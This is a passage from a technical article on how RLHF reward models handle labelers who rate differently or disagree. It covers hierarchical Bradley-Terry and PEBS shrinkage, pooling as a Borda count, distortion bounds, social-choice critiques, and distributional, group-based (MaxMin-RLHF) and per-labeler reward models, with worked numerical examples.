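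They then fitted a "hierarchical" Bradley-Terry model, which has two extra numbers for each clinician a:

P(a prefers answer i to answer j) = σ(γ_a + α_a(β_i − β_j))

Here β_i and β_j are the answers' scores. The slope α_a works like the slopes used to estimate reliability, so a clinician with a higher α_a separates good answers from bad ones more sharply. The researchers kept α_a between 0.5 and 2 and penalized values far from 1, which prevented the model from using an extreme slope to account for contradictory ratings.

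The offset γ_a is harder to interpret. Unlike an offset in someone's ratings, it doesn't cancel when two answers are compared. If γ_a is 1 and two answers are equally good, the formula gives a 73% chance that the clinician prefers i to j and, with the pair reversed, a 73% chance that they prefer j to i, though the two should add up to 100%. Such an offset makes sense only if the order of the pair records something, such as which answer appeared on the left.

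All eight fitted offsets were positive. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to prefer one answer over all the others. The offsets could also be positive if the data listed the preferred answer first in each pair, since a positive offset would then improve the fit regardless of what the clinicians thought.

As a check, the researchers looked at how each model ranked the answer they had approved for each question. The hierarchical model always ranked it in the top three, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry model sometimes ranked it last. The researchers concede that this measure isn't ideal, because they wrote these questions to have several plausible answers.

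They also assume that most differences between clinicians are legitimate, with some holding stricter standards than others. If so, a clinician's low average partly reflects a professional opinion, and centering would remove that opinion.

### Ties and strength labels

Labelers' habits still affect comparisons when the options include more than picking a winner. Ana may call any close comparison a tie, while Ben always picks a winner. If the developer drops ties, Ben's preferences have more influence than Ana's on the close comparisons.

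Strength labels vary in the same way, because one person's "much better" is another's "slightly better". This affects training if the strength sets a margin in the loss, as it did in Meta's Llama 2. Suppose "much better" sets a margin of 3 and "slightly better" a margin of 1. Ben prefers a cautious answer and calls it much better. Ana prefers the blunt one just as strongly, but she is more reserved and calls it slightly better. If d is the cautious answer's score minus the blunt one's, the total loss is

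−log σ(d − 3) − log σ(−d − 1)

This is lowest at d = 1, so the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the cautious answer. The prediction favors Ben's choice because he uses stronger words. Without margins, one vote on each side would have given a gap of zero.

Merging the options removes some of these differences but also loses some information. If "agree" and "strongly agree" count the same, it no longer matters who tends to choose the stronger option. Ali and colleagues tested this with the toxicity ratings from their experiment on combination rules. They merged the original five points into three (disagree, neutral and agree), then made a two-point version by dropping the neutral ratings. They tuned the same seven models on each version.

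| Version of the ratings | Average reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five points | 0.242 |
| Three points | 0.225 |
| Two points, without neutral ratings | 0.198 |

The five-point version reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point version, but the two-point version also had less data. Comparing five points with three is fairer because both versions keep every rating, and the five-point version's advantage there was about 8%. Coarser ratings also tie more often, which could leave fewer usable pairs for training. In this experiment, the extra detail seems to have helped more than any consistency gained by merging ratings.

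All participants used the five-point scale, so the experiment tests how much detail to keep after collecting ratings. It doesn't show how people would have answered if given only two or three options.

### Fitting a line for each labeler

A correction based on a labeler's average requires enough ratings to estimate that average reliably. If Ben had given only five ratings, his estimated average would typically be off by about 9 points, so subtracting it could add as much error as it removes.

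PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, corrects each labeler only as far as the number of ratings justifies. As Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes it, the developer first trains one reward model on everyone's preferences. The next step is to fit a straight line for each labeler j, relating the model's scores to that person's ratings:

rating = α_j × reward + β_j + error

The offset β_j is high for a generous labeler. The slope α_j is how many points labeler j's rating rises when the reward rises by 1.

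A line fitted to a handful of ratings can be badly wrong, so PEBS then pulls each labeler's slope and offset toward the population average. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

estimate = ω × labeler's own value + (1 − ω) × population average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across labelers, and V is the sampling variance of this labeler's own estimate. (This τ is unrelated to the penalty weight used in tuning.) When labelers differ a lot or someone has given many ratings, ω is close to 1 and PEBS gives most of the weight to the labeler's own line. To estimate τ², PEBS subtracts the average V from the variance of the fitted values across labelers, because sampling error makes labelers look more different than they are.

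For the offsets of people in the PRISM dataset, Raj estimates τ² at 115.7. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 23.5, so V is about 23.5²/n for a labeler with n ratings. Suppose the average offset is 60 and one labeler's own ratings suggest 80:

| Number of ratings | V | Weight ω | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 552 | 0.17 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 110 | 0.51 | 70.2 |
| 20 | 28 | 0.81 | 76.1 |
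| 100 | 6 | 0.95 | 79.1 |

In principle, fitting a line also helps when labelers see responses of different quality. If Ana rates better answers than Ben does and the reward model scores them higher, her high ratings don't make her look generous. Raj's implementation loses some of this protection because it centers the reward scores separately for each labeler. A labeler who saw unusually good answers then gets a high offset, which shrinkage pulls toward the average as if it were partly due to chance.

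Raj tested PEBS by using it to predict held-out ratings from 1,394 people in PRISM. He measured the root-mean-square error in points on PRISM's 100-point scale.

| Method | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line for everyone, though its predictions are still off by about 23 points. About four-fifths of the improvement came from giving each person a separate line, and the rest came from shrinkage. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and this kind of correction helped even after Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. On PRISM, then, PEBS mostly learns how high or low each person tends to rate.

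The improvement fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, a harder test because ratings within a conversation tend to be similar. A rival method, P-GenRM, which sorts people into learned types, achieved 8.13% in that test.

Shrinkage reduces the number of ratings needed per person but doesn't remove the need for them. With about three ratings per person, PEBS did worse than one line for everyone, but with five it did better. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match the single line.

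Even in the full data, PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. People with unusual rating habits and few ratings are most at risk, because the method pulls them toward the average. Raj recommends checking whether they come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. Demographics can't replace individual ratings, though. Of the six characteristics Raj examined, only gender was clearly related to people's offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

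Results on other datasets were mixed. PEBS reduced the error by 9.66% on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. On MultiPref, where people chose between responses on a five-point scale, the improvement was only 0.47%, although a formula that had accurately forecast the gains on other datasets predicted 18%. Raj attributes this to the method's assumption of bell-shaped variation, which five-point preferences don't have. A small gain is unsurprising for comparisons, because a labeler's generosity cancels out when they compare two responses, but that doesn't explain why the forecast was so far off.

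PEBS's worst results came on HelpSteer2, which has no labeler IDs, so Raj treated each of its five rated qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if it were a labeler. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS cut the error on coherence by 42% for a model built on Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. This may be because the Llama and Yi models gave very similar scores to different responses, and a line fitted to tightly bunched points can have almost any slope. On PRISM and PluriHarms, which have real labelers, PEBS helped with all three reward models that Raj tried, including one from the Llama family.

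### Same ranking, different scale

PEBS can't improve predictions of which response a person prefers. If the reward model scores A above B and the labeler's slope α_j is positive, then α_j × r_A + β_j is also greater than α_j × r_B + β_j, so the correction can change the distance between scores but not their order. On PRISM, the reward model picked the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs both with and without shrinkage. Only one of the 1,394 people had a negative slope, which reverses the order.

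PEBS therefore adjusts the rating scale for a labeler who likes blunt advice, but still ranks answers in the same order as it does for everyone else. If the shared reward model scores cautious answers higher, PEBS can learn that this labeler gives low ratings, but it will still predict a higher rating for the cautious answer than for the blunt one.

The correction can affect how confident the predictions are. Raj found that the Bradley-Terry loss on new pairs improved by 5.7% on average, although the typical pair barely changed and a minority of people accounted for the gain. Raj attributes the gain to people with unusual offsets, which is puzzling because an offset cancels when the same person rates both responses. Differences in slope would be a more natural explanation.

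The scale of the scores also matters when they are used as rewards to tune a language model. In one of Raj's experiments, tuning with uncorrected rewards failed once the model had moved some distance from its starting point, while tuning with corrected rewards kept working. But halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting point. If the correction made the rewards smaller, using the uncorrected rewards with a stronger penalty might have worked just as well.

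Correcting the ratings can change which answer ranks higher when a developer builds new comparisons from different people's ratings. If Ana's 78 and Ben's 60 were for two answers to the same prompt, the answer Ana rated would win on the raw ratings, but the one Ben rated would win after any of the corrections described earlier. A reward model retrained on the corrected pairs would learn a different preference.

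Raj relabeled PRISM's preference pairs with corrected rewards and then trained new models on them by direct preference optimization. Accuracy on people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for Llama-3-8B, in a single run, and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs for Mistral-7B. It isn't clear that the correction caused these gains. When the correction's slope is positive, the corrected and uncorrected rewards give the same winner within one person's pair. Relabeling the pair therefore replaces the person's recorded choice with the shared reward model's choice, which may help simply by removing noise. Relabeling the same pairs with uncorrected rewards would show how much of the gain depends on knowing each labeler's scale.

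## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

Suppose every labeler is careful, and the developer has corrected for how each of them uses the rating scale. They can still want different things. Students ask a chatbot for help with college applications. Answer A covers the application itself, and answer B adds a paragraph about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Six in ten students can't get the grant, and they prefer A by 1 unit of benefit because B wastes a little of their time. The other four in ten could get it, and they prefer B by 10 units. (This is a version, with made-up numbers, of a scenario from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*.)

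If each student simply picks a favorite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But B has the higher average benefit:

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4

Tuning can then make the model give A almost every time, even though A's lead is modest. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal case in which the tuned model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/τ), where τ is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, a τ of 1 would make the tuned model give A 60% of the time, which matches the share of students who prefer it. With a τ of 0.1, it would give A 98% of the time.

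### Choices don't show how much people care

More labels wouldn't help. Suppose the students who prefer A gained 10 units from it, and those who prefer B gained only 1. Every label would stay the same, but A's average benefit would now be 5.6 units higher than B's. A method that uses only the labels has to rank A and B the same way in both cases, so its ranking is wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result that holds even with unlimited comparisons.

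A developer could ask students how much they care, but would then have to compare different students' answers, and economists have long disputed whether such comparisons mean anything. Students' choices can't show whose benefits are larger, because multiplying all of one student's benefits by ten would change none of that student's choices. Money would provide a common unit, but poor students can offer less of it for anything, including information about grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting favorites avoids these problems only by treating every preference as equally strong, which is also a judgment about how to compare people.

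### Pooling ranks responses by Borda count

When there are more than two responses, the score of each one also depends on how it does against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in 18th-century France. A response's Borda count is its average share of the vote against each alternative:

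Borda(A) = average over every other response X of P(a random labeler prefers A to X)

The proof applies when labelers differ in ways that aren't included in the reward model's input, such as income. It also assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, that the developer has unlimited labels, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. When the loss is at its lowest, every response satisfies

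average over X of σ(r_A − r_X) = Borda(A)

The left side is the share of comparisons that the reward model expects A to win. It goes up whenever A's score does, so the response with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score. (Ernst Zermelo worked out this equation in 1929 as a way to rate players in tournaments.)

A third answer, C, is a rambling version of B, and everyone prefers B to C. Students who can't get the grant rank the answers A, B, C, and those who can get it rank them B, C, A.

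| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count | Reward score, with A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats each of the others head to head, but B gets the highest score. The reward model predicts that 58% of students would choose B over A, but 60% actually choose A. No three scores can reproduce all three vote shares, and these scores minimize the Bradley-Terry loss.

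Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would rank A first again. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. Majority voting can therefore change which response ranks first and exaggerate the gaps between responses.

Borda count tends to favor responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. The result can be a sensible compromise or a bland response. Borda count also gives a rough indication of how much people care, because it counts how far apart two responses are in each person's ranking. Students who can get the grant rank C between B and A, so their preference for B over A counts as two places, while everyone else ranks A only one place above B.

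Here the Borda count favors the answer with the higher average benefit, but only because C was a poor copy of B. If C had been a rambling version of A instead, A's Borda count would have been 80% and B's 40%, even though the students' opinions of A and B would have been the same.

### The mix of comparisons can change the winner

Developers rarely show labelers every pair equally often. This table shows what happens to the original three answers as A against B becomes more common, with the remaining comparisons split evenly between the other two pairs:

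| Share of comparisons between A and B | Which of the two scores higher |
|---|---|
| One third | B, by 0.31 |
| Half | Neither |
| Four fifths | A, by 0.29 |
| All | A, by 0.41 |

Each person's preferences are the same in all of these rows. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when no set of scores fits people's choices exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developer samples. If a single set of scores did fit exactly, the mix of sampled responses wouldn't matter, given enough data. Even then, according to *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), Borda count and the Bradley-Terry ranking can differ if some pairs are never compared.

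A developer can easily create an uneven mix by accident. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of collecting extra labels on long or controversial responses. Asking for more labels whenever people disagree has a similar effect.

The mix of labelers matters in the same way. "Six in ten" in the original example refers to labels, which may not match the share of people. If each of four students who prefer B labels three times as many comparisons as each of six who prefer A, two-thirds of the labels favor B, and its score is higher than A's by ln 2, or about 0.69. It also matters who labels which pairs. If the students who can get the grant only compare B with C, the data won't include their preference for B over A.

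### How much average benefit pooling can lose

So far, each student has always picked their favorite. Real people are less consistent, which can surprisingly help. Suppose a student who prefers one answer by d units picks it with probability σ(d). The students who prefer A by 1 unit then choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 10 units choose it almost every time, so B wins with 56% of the labels. If the students who prefer A chose it more than 83% of the time, A would win again.

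Choices can therefore show how strongly people hold their preferences, but only if people waver more when they care less. Developers who reward consistency or take majority votes may remove some of this information along with the careless labels.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this idea to work out how badly a method can do. They define its distortion as

distortion = highest achievable average benefit / average benefit the method achieves

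for the population on which the method does worst, given unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get half the benefit they might have had.

They assume that each person's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers A to B with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)), where u_A and u_B are that person's benefits from A and B. Everyone has the same β, and a higher β means more decisive choices. They consider one prompt at a time, which leaves out a reward model's mistakes on new prompts. The table shows their bounds for a few values of β, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

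| Chance of picking the worse response when the difference is as large as possible | Best distortion any method can guarantee from one label per person | Distortion that pooling is certain not to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The middle column is (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), and the last column is its square. The true worst case for pooling lies between the two columns, and for large β it is at least about twice the value in the middle column.

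No method can do better than the middle column because strong minority preferences can exactly cancel weak majority ones. In an example for the 1% row, 19% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other, while the other 81% get 0.1 from every ordinary response and nothing from the special one. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, so no method can identify the special response from the labels, even though its average benefit is 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others.

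Nash learning from human feedback achieves the values in the middle column. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes, instead of scoring each response. Its worst case is better, but it doesn't do better in every case. With the decisive students and the three answers above, it would always choose A, which beats both of the others but has a lower average benefit than B.

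Pooling can do much worse once the penalty limits how far the model may move. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which almost all comparisons involve one very popular response that the starting model hardly ever gives. The tuned model has to choose mainly between two other responses, and the reward model has learned about those two mostly from comparisons with the popular one. A few people who strongly prefer the worse of the two can make it look better in those comparisons. Here the distortion grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the developer draws the two responses in each pair in a correlated way. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the pairs come from the model being tuned.

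These are worst cases, and they assume that everyone shares the same β, which makes one person's unit of benefit comparable with another's. Someone who skims may care as much as someone who reads carefully but will contradict themselves more often, and under the theory this would count as caring less.

A little evidence suggests that people are less consistent when their preferences are weaker. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 comparisons on two occasions. They preferred the same response both times in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 59% of those where they had first called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

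Measured losses can also be far smaller than the bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and used other ratings to measure benefit directly. Nash learning gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.28, so the best fixed choice for that group would have given its members 28% more benefit. Letting the choice depend on people's groups reduced the distortion to 1.08. Coffee is a matter of taste with little at stake, so the result can't show what would happen with the Pell Grant.

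### The case for treating alignment as voting

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that a developer who pools labels has already adopted a voting rule and should choose one deliberately. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, have compared such rules for decades. Conitzer and colleagues suggest, for example, having members of a jury rank the same responses and combining their rankings by an explicit rule before training the reward model. They expect this to be fairer, catch more mistakes and win more public support.

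The choice of rule can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Most voters prefer option A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. C wins by Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which resolves the conflict by dropping the narrowest majority. A reward model has to rank all three, and any ranking will contradict a majority.

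*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by Kenneth Arrow to RLHF and concludes that any democratic process meeting the theorem's conditions would have to give one person all the authority. The theorem, from 1951, is about rules for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings and always produce a complete, consistent order. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A against B must also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets all these conditions.

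That follows from the theorem, but a developer can avoid it by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. Pooled reward models give up independence, as when adding a rambling copy of B changed the order of A and B although nobody had changed their mind about either. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that independence must be given up, which leaves many rules to choose from. One of them, Borda count, keeps a weaker version of independence, in which the group's choice between two responses may also depend on how many other responses each person ranks between them.

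Arrow's theorem is also only about rankings, so it doesn't apply if the developer has measures of benefit that are comparable between people. It doesn't imply that any particular set of labelers is in conflict, because it concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. If nearly everyone prefers the same answer, most reasonable rules will choose it.

Giving up independence creates a practical problem for chatbots, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. The number of copies of each answer in the data depends largely on chance in sampling, and it can affect the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors. The developer then has to decide what counts as close, such as whether a version of B with the grant paragraph at the end is a copy or a different answer.

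If everyone prefers one response to another, Borda count always ranks it higher, but a real reward model may not. The model scores all responses with the same parameters, so fitting common comparisons better can make it fit rare ones worse. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a model with fixed text features and a trainable final layer can rank two responses in the opposite order from every labeler.

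Labelers could also vote strategically. In the college example, the students who prefer A could pretend to prefer the rambling C to B. B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Ratings have the same weakness. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a labeler who thinks a response deserves a 3 out of 10 when two others give it a 6. By reporting 0, that labeler pulls the average down from 5 to 4, though the median stays at 6. Paid labelers who never use the chatbot have little reason to do this, but members of the public who give feedback on a product they use might have more.

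Voting theory is harder to apply to preference data than to elections because it usually assumes that everyone ranks the same short list. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeler, and a chatbot can give an unlimited number of answers. A developer therefore can't simply replace Borda count with ranked pairs in an existing dataset. A jury of labelers who all rank the same answers would provide the missing rankings, but it would cost several times as much per prompt.

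### When one score is good enough

Developers can reply that most preference data has nothing to do with grants or politics. When people compare two explanations of photosynthesis, for example, they mostly want one that is correct and easy to read. Halpern and colleagues accept that pooling has worked well on tasks where labelers largely agree.

The theory partly supports this reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks responses by average benefit if each person's departures from the average opinion behave like independent random noise of the same kind for every response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the pooled choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly if the difference in noise between two responses follows a bell-shaped logistic curve. Someone's dislike of one metaphor can be treated as random noise, but a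 constant preference for shorter answers can't, because it moves that person's judgments away from the average in the same direction each time.

Zhang and colleagues found that length, detail and format were the most likely causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. Most disagreement may well be about style, but style preferences don't necessarily cancel out like noise. Correctness may not settle a comparison. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that labelers can weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently. Two people may agree about which of two answers to a grieving user is more accurate and still disagree about which is better.

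When raters prefer different styles, a reward model trained on their pooled choices can fail to predict what they choose. In a small simulation, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, programmed 20 artificial raters to prefer short answers, 20 to prefer long ones and 20 to prefer technical ones of medium length. A reward model trained on all 60 raters' choices predicted 46.9% of new choices correctly, no better than chance. Separate models for automatically detected groups of raters predicted 67.9% correctly.

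The researchers programmed the simulated raters to disagree, so the simulation can't show how often real labelers disagree like this. They also describe the result as a majority dominating minorities, although the three groups they programmed were equal in size. The simulation does illustrate that a single score can serve almost nobody when raters' tastes are incompatible.

Even then, the loss may be small. If people who like long answers care about length as much as people who like short ones, following the larger group also gives the higher average benefit, and the smaller group puts up with some annoyance. The loss from pooling is largest when the smaller group has far more at stake, as the low-income students do. This can happen with style too, for example if most people slightly prefer a table that a blind user can't follow through a screen reader.

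A developer therefore can't judge the risk by topic alone, and the share of labels on each side doesn't show how much is at stake. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some simple models of how preferences vary, two comparisons per labeler are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, but one is not. To use this method, the developer has to know which labels came from the same person.

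## Reward models that keep labelers' differences

A reward model doesn't have to give each response one score. It can predict a spread of scores, a separate score for each group of labelers, or what each individual labeler would say. These options need different data and leave the developer with different ways to pick a response:

| What the model predicts | Labels it needs | Labeler IDs | How the developer picks a response |
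|---|---|---|---|
| A spread of scores per response | Preferably several per comparison | Not needed | Highest average, perhaps with a penalty for disagreement |
| One score per group | Enough per person to tell the groups apart | Needed | Weighted average, or the score of the worst-off group |
| One score per labeler | A handful to dozens per person | Needed | Predicted vote of chosen labelers, or the user's own predicted score |

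### A spread of scores for each response

Zhang and colleagues, who found that ordinary reward models favor one response about as strongly when labelers split as when they agree, also proposed a replacement. Their mean-and-variance model gives each response a bell curve of scores, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ that measures how much opinions vary. The difference between two responses' scores then also follows a bell curve:

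r_A − r_B has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for labelers judging two similar responses alike. During training, ρ is higher for pairs that a larger share of labelers called a tie.

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a strong preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to B with the signs reversed. The area under the curve between two cut-offs is the predicted share of labelers who would give that label. Suppose A and B have the same average score and ρ is zero:

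| Spread of each response's scores | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Strong preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.5 | 19% | 33% | 48% |

An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases. Training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted shares:

loss = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

Here q_k is the share of labelers who gave label k, and p_k is the predicted share. The q_k values form a soft label with five options instead of two.

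Small score gaps had not helped distinguish split comparisons from agreed ones, so Zhang and colleagues also used the new model's spreads. The table gives each model's AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen split comparison as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one.

| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
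| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating, 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The paper's main reported gain, 0.16, matches the mean-and-variance model's gain on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, that model gained only 0.09, while a model that predicts how many labelers would give each rating gained 0.16. Accuracy at picking the preferred response barely changed (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref).

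An AUROC of 0.615 still means ranking the two comparisons wrongly almost four times in ten. The baseline was also oddly weak. A score below 0.5 means that small gaps were more often a sign of agreement. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.40 on MultiPref, so treating its *large* gaps as the warning sign would have scored 0.60, nearly as good as the new model. (Perhaps responses that differ a lot, for instance in length, tend both to get very different scores and to divide people.)

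Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive comparisons or handling them separately during tuning. They also used the rating model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers. Of the 50 prompts the rating model ranked as most divisive, 21 were ones that some language models complied with and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance in all 21 cases.

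The idea dates from 2023, when Siththaranjan and colleagues called it distributional preference learning. One of their versions also learns an average and a spread, but needs only one label per comparison:

loss = −log Φ((μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(σ_chosen² + σ_rejected²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A wide spread pulls the predicted probability toward one half. In Zhang and colleagues' later test on MultiPref, a model trained with this loss had an AUROC of 0.549 and picked the preferred response 53.3% of the time. The loss ignores ties and the strength of preferences, so the model had less to learn from.

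Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, mixed together without marking which question the labelers had answered. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels and 53% with both. The lower figure for the mixed data showed that the method had detected a conflict, which came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with different values.

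The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of them. A version that predicts the probability of each of several possible scores preferred it for 32.1% when it ranked responses by their average predicted score, and for 13.4% when it ranked them by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either ranking, two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

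Ranking by a low percentile gives a near-veto to whoever dislikes a response most. That makes sense for jailbreaks but would be a poor rule for the college chatbot. Including the paragraph about the Pell Grant raises the response's value by 10 units for four students in ten and lowers it by 1 for the others. The 1st percentile of that change is −1, so the rule would leave the paragraph out despite an average benefit of 3.4 units.

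### Separate scores for inferred groups

A developer with labeler IDs can look for groups of labelers whose preferences differ from other groups' and train a reward model for each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with expectation-maximization, the method behind Dawid-Skene, but infers each person's group instead of each item's true label. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. Each labeler joins the group whose model gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together. Each model then trains on its own members' labels, and the two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

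Having more labels from each person makes it much easier to tell which model fits that person's preferences. Suppose one model gives each of a labeler's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5. The evidence favors the first model by about 2 to 1 after two choices and 29 to 1 after ten.

The language model still needs one goal, and MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the average score of whichever group is worst off, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In each round of tuning, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and updates the model in that group's favor. Suppose 80% of labelers like long answers and 20% like short ones:

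| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average weighted by group size | Worst-off group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Short | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 3 |

Averaging picks the long answer, and the worst-off rule picks the medium one.

The worst-off rule depends on comparing one group's scores with another's, and preference labels don't support that comparison. A Bradley-Terry model learns only the gaps between scores, so adding 6 to all of the minority's scores would fit the minority's choices equally well. The minority would then score the answers 7, 12 and 14, the majority would become the worst-off group under the medium answer, and the rule would pick the long one. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because the extra 6 points raise every answer's average by the same amount. A developer could instead measure each group's gain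 over the untuned model, but the rule would then ignore how badly the untuned model served each group.

The rule also ignores group size, so a group of 2% counts as much as one of 98%. Splitting people into more groups can change which group is worst off. The smallest group might consist of people who labeled carelessly in the same way.

Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiments used GPT-4 to simulate labelers, each following an instruction about style. With two groups of equal size, a pooled reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's. Expectation-maximization sorted 60 simulated people into the correct groups within four rounds.

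They then tuned a language model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's. On one of the datasets, the model tuned with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. The model tuned on pooled labels from the ten-to-one mixture won 55.1% and 45.1%. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little. The simulated people also each followed one clear instruction, which makes them much easier to sort than real people.

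A small test on real labelers was less encouraging. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 of the workers who had compared summaries for OpenAI into two groups. The pooled model was right 52.1% of the time, and the group models 53.2% and 52.7%. All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the models had learned little about anyone's preferences.

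The groups may not have been real either. Shashidhar and colleagues represented each worker by a list of eight learned numbers and found pairs of workers with similarities as extreme as 0.80 and −0.88. Among 21 random lists of that length, about two pairs would be at least that similar or dissimilar. With 16 numbers for each of 21 workers, the most extreme similarities they report were only 0.45 and −0.38, and they were between different pairs of people than before. With 16 numbers for each of 40 workers, they found similarities of 0.68 and −0.73, but 40 people form 780 pairs instead of 210, so chance alone produces more extreme similarities.

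### Predicting each labeler, then choosing a jury

In jury learning, the developer states whose opinions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Jury Learning* to judge whether online comments are toxic, but a jury's predicted average rating of a chatbot response could also serve as a reward.

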